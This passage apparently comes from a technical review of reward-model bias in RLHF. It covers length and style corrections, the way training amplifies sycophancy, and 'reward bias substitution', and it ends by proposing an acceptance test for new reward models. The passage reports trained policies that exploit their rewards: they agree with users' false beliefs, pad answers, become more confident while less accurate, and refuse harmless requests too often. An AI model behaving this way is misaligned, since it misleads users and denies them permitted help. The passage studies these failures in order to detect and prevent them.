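| Redesigned pairs | New responses, checks and retraining | Comparisons within each prompt | Keeps the content if the pairs set it against filler |

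Statistical corrections take much less work than designing new pairs. Huang and colleagues' method processed 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. Most corrections also cover every prompt that has scores or votes, while designed pairs cover only the prompts and attributes that developers choose. But a correction can't supply information the reward model lacks, so if the model never learned to recognise a wrong answer, making it ignore length will not teach it to.

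Liu and colleagues compared BiasReducer with two ways of fine-tuning the same five reward models on new pairs:

| Method | RM-Bench, hard | Arena votes against style | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuning with swapped responses | 56.7% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| Fine-tuning with controlled rewrites | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| BiasReducer, several edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

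The correction did better on average, but that is not strong evidence against redesigning data. A reward model that simply penalised style would also score well on the first two tests, as SOLAR did on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. One of the five models scored 50.7% on the Arena votes before BiasReducer raised it to 69.6%, which may be overcorrection. Briefly fine-tuning a finished reward model may also do less than training on better pairs from the start.

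Developers can make a correction safer by tuning it on a small designed dataset. They could write 400 pairs with the same content at two lengths and ask people which version they prefer. They could then set the strength of the correction so that the reward model chooses the longer version about as often as people do. With 400 pairs, the measured rate at which people prefer the longer version would be accurate to within about five percentage points. Including several pairs for each type of prompt would also show whether the same strength suits requests for a quick answer and requests for a full explanation.

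## Testing whether the trained policy has moved to another bias

Most of the audits described so far score responses collected or written in advance. A policy in training generates its own responses, and it increasingly produces whatever scores well. It can therefore produce kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the test set, and nobody has checked how the reward model scores them. Removing one bias can also lead the policy to exploit another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. To detect either problem, developers have to optimize a policy against the new reward model and examine the policy's responses.

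### When rare answers score highest

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward model increases an unwanted behaviour. Their example is sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For one prompt, let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with the mistake. The ideal policy from the first section reweights each answer by e^(r/β). Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers and m₀ its average over correcting ones. Then:

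change in share of agreeing answers = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀]

Training barely changes a policy that almost always corrects the user, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Otherwise, the direction of the change depends on the averages of e^(r/β), not on the average scores. When β is small, a few answers with very high scores can determine these averages.

Suppose half of the starting policy's answers agree with the mistake. Every correcting answer scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score 0 and 10%, perhaps those with an especially warm opening, score 3. The reward model ranks a correcting answer above an agreeing one 90% of the time, and correcting answers average 1 while agreeing answers average 0.3.

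| Optimization | Answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Training with β = 2 | 45% |
| Training with β = 1 | 52% |
| Training with β = 0.5 | 85% |
| Best of 4 | 23% |
| Best of 16 | 56% |
| Best of 64 | 96% |

The policy becomes less sycophantic under weak optimization but much more sycophantic under strong optimization, so a developer who tried only best-of-4 would approve this reward model.

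Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took questions with known answers and wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. In a best-of-N test, agreement rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others. Reward scores were used both to sort the prompts and to select the best-of-N answers, so part of this result was inevitable, but the answers used for sorting came from a different model than those in the best-of-N test.

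Shapira and colleagues also trace the average gap to the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, it equals the average log-odds with which labellers prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. If labellers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is about −0.1, even though they usually prefer agreement in nine of the ten pairs. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when labellers write their own prompts, since they may share the mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but having different people write the prompts and label the answers would be an easy precaution.

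Shapira and colleagues propose correcting this by subtracting a penalty from the score of every agreeing answer. The penalty is β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the example with β at 0.5, it is 0.86 points and returns the share of agreeing answers to 50%. They prove that no smaller change to the trained policy would prevent the increase, but they did not train a policy with this penalty. The penalty also targets a single bias, so it needs the same tests for side effects as any other correction.

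### How far policies went beyond their training pairs

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected human preferences on more than 40,000 pairs and trained one reward model on the English pairs and another on the multilingual ones. Preferred responses were 9% to 19% longer than rejected ones in the English subsets and 4% longer in the multilingual subset. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B against each reward model and, for comparison, against an earlier NVIDIA reward model.

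The table gives each reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench and its style weight, estimated with the rough calculation used earlier. The last three columns give averages over the policies' answers to 1,024 user requests from the WildBench benchmark.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Style weight | Characters | Headings | List items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | | | 3,790 | 0.6 | 11.0 |
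| English | 92.1% | 71.1% | 0.78 | 13,133 | 9.7 | 29.0 |
| Multilingual | 86.5% | 80.0% | 0.24 | 3,607 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| Earlier NVIDIA model | 92.2% | 48.0% | 1.27 | 4,154 | 1.7 | 18.3 |

Training against the English reward model more than tripled the length of the policy's answers. Preferred responses averaged only 2,285 characters even in the programming subset, which had the longest responses. RM-Bench scores would not have predicted this increase, because they showed much more style bias in the earlier reward model, whose policy's answers grew by only 10%. The researchers trained each policy on prompts from its own reward model's data, which may explain part of the difference. The spread of the reward models' scores may also have differed, which accuracy doesn't measure.

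The multilingual policy kept its answers short but used more headings. Wang and colleagues point out that preferred responses in its data had 3.6 times as many headings as the others but only 7% more list items. The policy's change resembles a switch from one style to another after training on pairs nearly balanced for length. But the balance was not deliberate, the absolute increase in headings was small, and the experiment had no unbalanced version for comparison.

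It is less clear that the long answers were worse. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the English policy scored 87.0, compared with 62.4 for the starting policy and 69.8 for the multilingual one. The multilingual reward model therefore produced the weaker policy despite its better RM-Bench score. However, language models judged these tests and may score long answers higher. When a user asked for a folk tune in a text-based notation, the English policy also supplied a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips on composing. Wang and colleagues argue that beginners may want all this and that others can skip it. That is reasonable for one answer, but the average answer was 13,000 characters long, or around 2,000 words.

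### Possible outcomes of removing one bias

Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They classify the result by whether true quality changed and whether any irrelevant style feature changed other than the one the developers targeted.

| True quality | Other style features stay the same | Another style feature changes |
|---|---|---|
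| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The outcome can also depend on the data developers used to fit the correction. A length correction may succeed when fitted to human labels but fail when fitted to a language model's labels.

The classification counts a change in either direction, so a length correction that also reduced needless headings would be a "contaminated" success. Developers should record the direction of each change and decide whether it is harmful.

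Another feature can change because it correlates with the targeted one. If the policy's longer answers contain more hedging, a reward that favours shorter answers will also favour more confident ones.

A second cause is competition between features, which can happen even when the features are uncorrelated. Suppose a reward gives equal weight to length, confidence and correctness, and the three vary equally and independently. The best of 64 answers will then be about 1.35 standard deviations above average on each. If the developers remove length from the reward, the best answer will be about 1.66 standard deviations above average on the other two. Correctness improves, but confidence rises just as much, even though its weight in the reward hasn't changed. The same thing happens if developers stop training at a fixed distance from the starting policy. If they keep β fixed, removing length doesn't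 change the ideal policy's confidence.

### What a fixed test set cannot distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues prove that success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection can all produce the same score on a fixed test set. This holds for every possible scoring method, even one that uses the true quality of each response.

Their proof uses a reward that adds up length, a second style feature and true quality. The correction removes length. In the test set, the three features are uncorrelated, so every test result is the same whichever policy the developers later train. In the starting policy's own answers, however, the features may be correlated. If each feature has a standard deviation of one, the correction changes the average of the second style feature, or of quality, by:

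−(correlation of that feature with length) / β

The next table applies this formula with β at 1, taking confidence as the second feature.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
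| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the published proof, the second feature correlates positively with length, so it falls when length falls. The table uses a negative correlation instead to show the more worrying case, where the policy loses its length bias but becomes more biased toward the second feature.

The theorem shows only that a fixed test can fail, and fixed tests do carry information. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that the accuracy of ten reward models on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results.

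The proof also depends on the test responses not coming from the starting policy. If they came from that policy and β is known, developers can estimate the effect of training by weighting each response by e^(r/β). This works poorly when rare answers matter most. In the sycophancy example, only 5% of the starting policy's answers had the highest score, so a sample of 20 would include none of them 36% of the time.

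A second theorem states that answers from the policies trained with and without the correction, a measure of true quality, and a list of the style features that should not matter are sufficient to tell the outcomes apart. The theorem nearly restates the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by exactly these measurements. The measurements are hard to get in practice. If the list omits a feature, substitution onto that feature will look like overcorrection, and a contaminated success will look like a clean one.

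Ranking tests also don't measure the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation of scores on a fixed set of responses before and after a correction.

Their proof covers corrections applied to a reward. They expect the same limit to hold for DPO on redesigned pairs but do not prove it. The example still works for a separate reward model if retraining on redesigned pairs happens to produce the corrected score, because the proof doesn't depend on how developers obtained that score.

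### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for substitution in practice. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward was the score from a Skywork reward model minus 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They ran each version with four random seeds.

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that need a written answer, and the model also had to give the probability that its answer was right. MMLU is multiple choice.

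| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the larger penalty, answers became shorter as intended, but the policy got more factual questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence. Its stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the chance that a right answer had a higher stated probability than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. None of this happened in training without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked.

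The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence that substitution caused it. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues plausibly argue that reward models score hedged answers lower and that a length penalty removes hedges. But they did not test whether a higher reward for confidence drove the change, or count how often the policy declined to answer. Overcorrection with a small side effect on confidence would produce much the same results.

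There was also little length bias to correct. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, partly because training capped them at 256. The smaller penalty brought length back to about its starting level, and its effect on accuracy was within the noise. Only the larger penalty, which made answers much shorter than that, clearly reduced accuracy. The size of the drop is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy ran from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

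### Evidence from other corrections

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tested the same kind of penalty on three other models. According to Lamparth and colleagues, quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was that the models refused too often. This side effect differs from overconfidence, but the evidence consists of examples, with no measured comparison to a policy trained without the penalty.

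Sycophancy could also increase when answers get shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Yet in the penalty experiment, the policies did not abandon correct answers significantly more often. A correlation between two features therefore makes substitution possible but not certain, although endorsing someone's conduct and abandoning a correct answer may be different behaviours.

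Lamparth and colleagues retested two published corrections, using best-of-64 selection with five reward models. After Huang and colleagues' correction, the four newer reward models tended to favour shorter answers to open-ended prompts and longer answers to mathematics problems. In length-corrected comparisons, the answers selected after this correction were significantly worse than those selected before it for two reward models, better for two and about equal for one. All the differences were under two percentage points. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for AllenAI's model. The second correction, which removes the verbosity direction, made selections worse again, but only for AllenAI's model. These tests did not measure other style features, so the failures could be due to overcorrection or a shift to another bias.

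Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 works on reducing reward bias. In five, counting the two retests, the policy's quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out a shift to another bias. The remaining 13 did not isolate the effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's answers.

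The survey includes most of the data methods in earlier sections, such as length balancing, swapped responses and counterfactual pairs, but none of the studies it covers fully tested for substitution. Srivastava and colleagues came closest by tracking length and refusals. Responses selected by best-of-N with their reward model refused harmless requests only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than those selected with the ordinary one. *Patterning in Practice* provides a clearer warning. It changed the weights of Skywork's pairs to reduce style bias, and accuracy on one group of easy safety comparisons fell by 44 points because the new weights reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. That study did not train a policy, so we don't know whether one would have started refusing harmless requests.

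Designed pairs should reduce one cause of substitution, because a reward model trained to ignore only filler still rewards a useful caveat. But pairs that remove a preference for length don't remove any preference for headings or confidence, and competition between features can still increase both. Developers who redesign their data therefore need to test the policy too.

### An acceptance test

The recommendations from Lamparth and colleagues can be turned into a procedure for deciding whether to replace an old reward model with a new one:

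1. Choose two starting policies from different model families, because the same reward model can succeed with one and fail with the other.
2. Before any run, write down the target feature, the other features to watch, the measure of correctness and a limit for each.
3. Rescale the new reward model's scores to have the same standard deviation as the old one's on a fixed set of responses. Otherwise, the comparison also changes the strength of optimization.
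4. Optimize each starting policy against both reward models, using the same prompts and settings.
5. Compare the answers on new prompts, and accept the new reward model only if every limit holds for both policies.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The results above are good reasons for also tracking headings, lists and refusals of harmless requests. Developers need to measure correctness with something they did not use to train the reward model, such as an answer key. The test should include questions that need a written answer, since multiple-choice questions did not reveal the damage in the penalty experiment. For open-ended requests, developers can have responses judged by people or by a model that did not supply the training labels.

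Best-of-N is easier than training a policy because it requires no training and so has no variation between training runs. N should be large, since best-of-4 led to the wrong conclusion in the sycophancy example. But best-of-N can raise other features through competition alone. If a reward model fails the test for that reason and the developers plan to train with a fixed β, they should repeat the test with short training runs and several seeds.

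By default, Lamparth and colleagues count a change only if it is larger than chance would produce. Under that rule, almost any model will pass a small test because the margins of error are wide. The smaller length penalty would pass, for example, although its 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy extended down to 0.47. It is safer to set the largest acceptable change in advance and require the whole 95% interval to fall within that limit. If an interval extends past the limit on one side, the developer needs more data before accepting the model.

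### One pass and one fail

Suppose a developer has two new reward models, A and B, both trained on pairs redesigned to remove a length bias and equally accurate on RM-Bench. The developer runs best-of-64 with two starting policies and several thousand prompts. The invented figures below are 95% intervals for the change from the old reward model.

| Measure | Limit | A, first policy | A, second policy | B, first policy | B, second policy |
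|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | At least 10% shorter | −21% to −17% | −16% to −12% | −23% to −19% | −20% to −16% |
| Correct written answers, points | At most 2 lower | −0.4 to +1.6 | −1.1 to +0.9 | −0.6 to +1.4 | −5.0 to −3.0 |
| Stated confidence, points | Within 3 | +0.2 to +1.4 | +0.5 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +2.1 | +3.6 to +4.8 |
| Agreement with a wrong suggestion, points | At most 2 higher | −0.8 to +1.2 | −0.3 to +1.7 | −1.0 to +1.0 | −0.6 to +1.4 |
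| Headings per answer | At most 0.3 more | 0.0 to +0.2 | −0.1 to +0.1 | 0.0 to +0.2 | 0.0 to +0.2 |
| Refusals of harmless requests, points | At most 1 higher | −0.3 to +0.5 | −0.2 to +0.6 | −0.2 to +0.6 | −0.1 to +0.7 |

Model A passes, but Model B fails because the second policy became less accurate and more confident, which is harmful substitution in the classification above. Averaging the two policies' results would have hidden the failure, since the average changes of −1.8 points in correctness and about +2.9 in confidence are within the limits.

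The developer should next find out whether B's correction was too strong or removed something useful. Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the test with weaker versions of a correction. With redesigned data, that means training reward models on several mixtures of old and new pairs. If a weaker version improves on the old reward model, the full correction went too far. If none does, length probably carried information about quality, and the pairs need to contrast useful content with filler more carefully. The developer could also add pairs of equal length in which a hedged correct answer beats a confident wrong one. That would be another correction, so the developer would have to repeat the whole test on the new reward model.

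Model A passed only on the features in the table. To look for others, the developer can train a classifier on style features other than length to distinguish answers selected by A from answers selected by the old reward model. If the classifier succeeds, for example because A's answers open differently, the developer should check whether readers mind the difference, add that feature to the list and repeat the test on new prompts.
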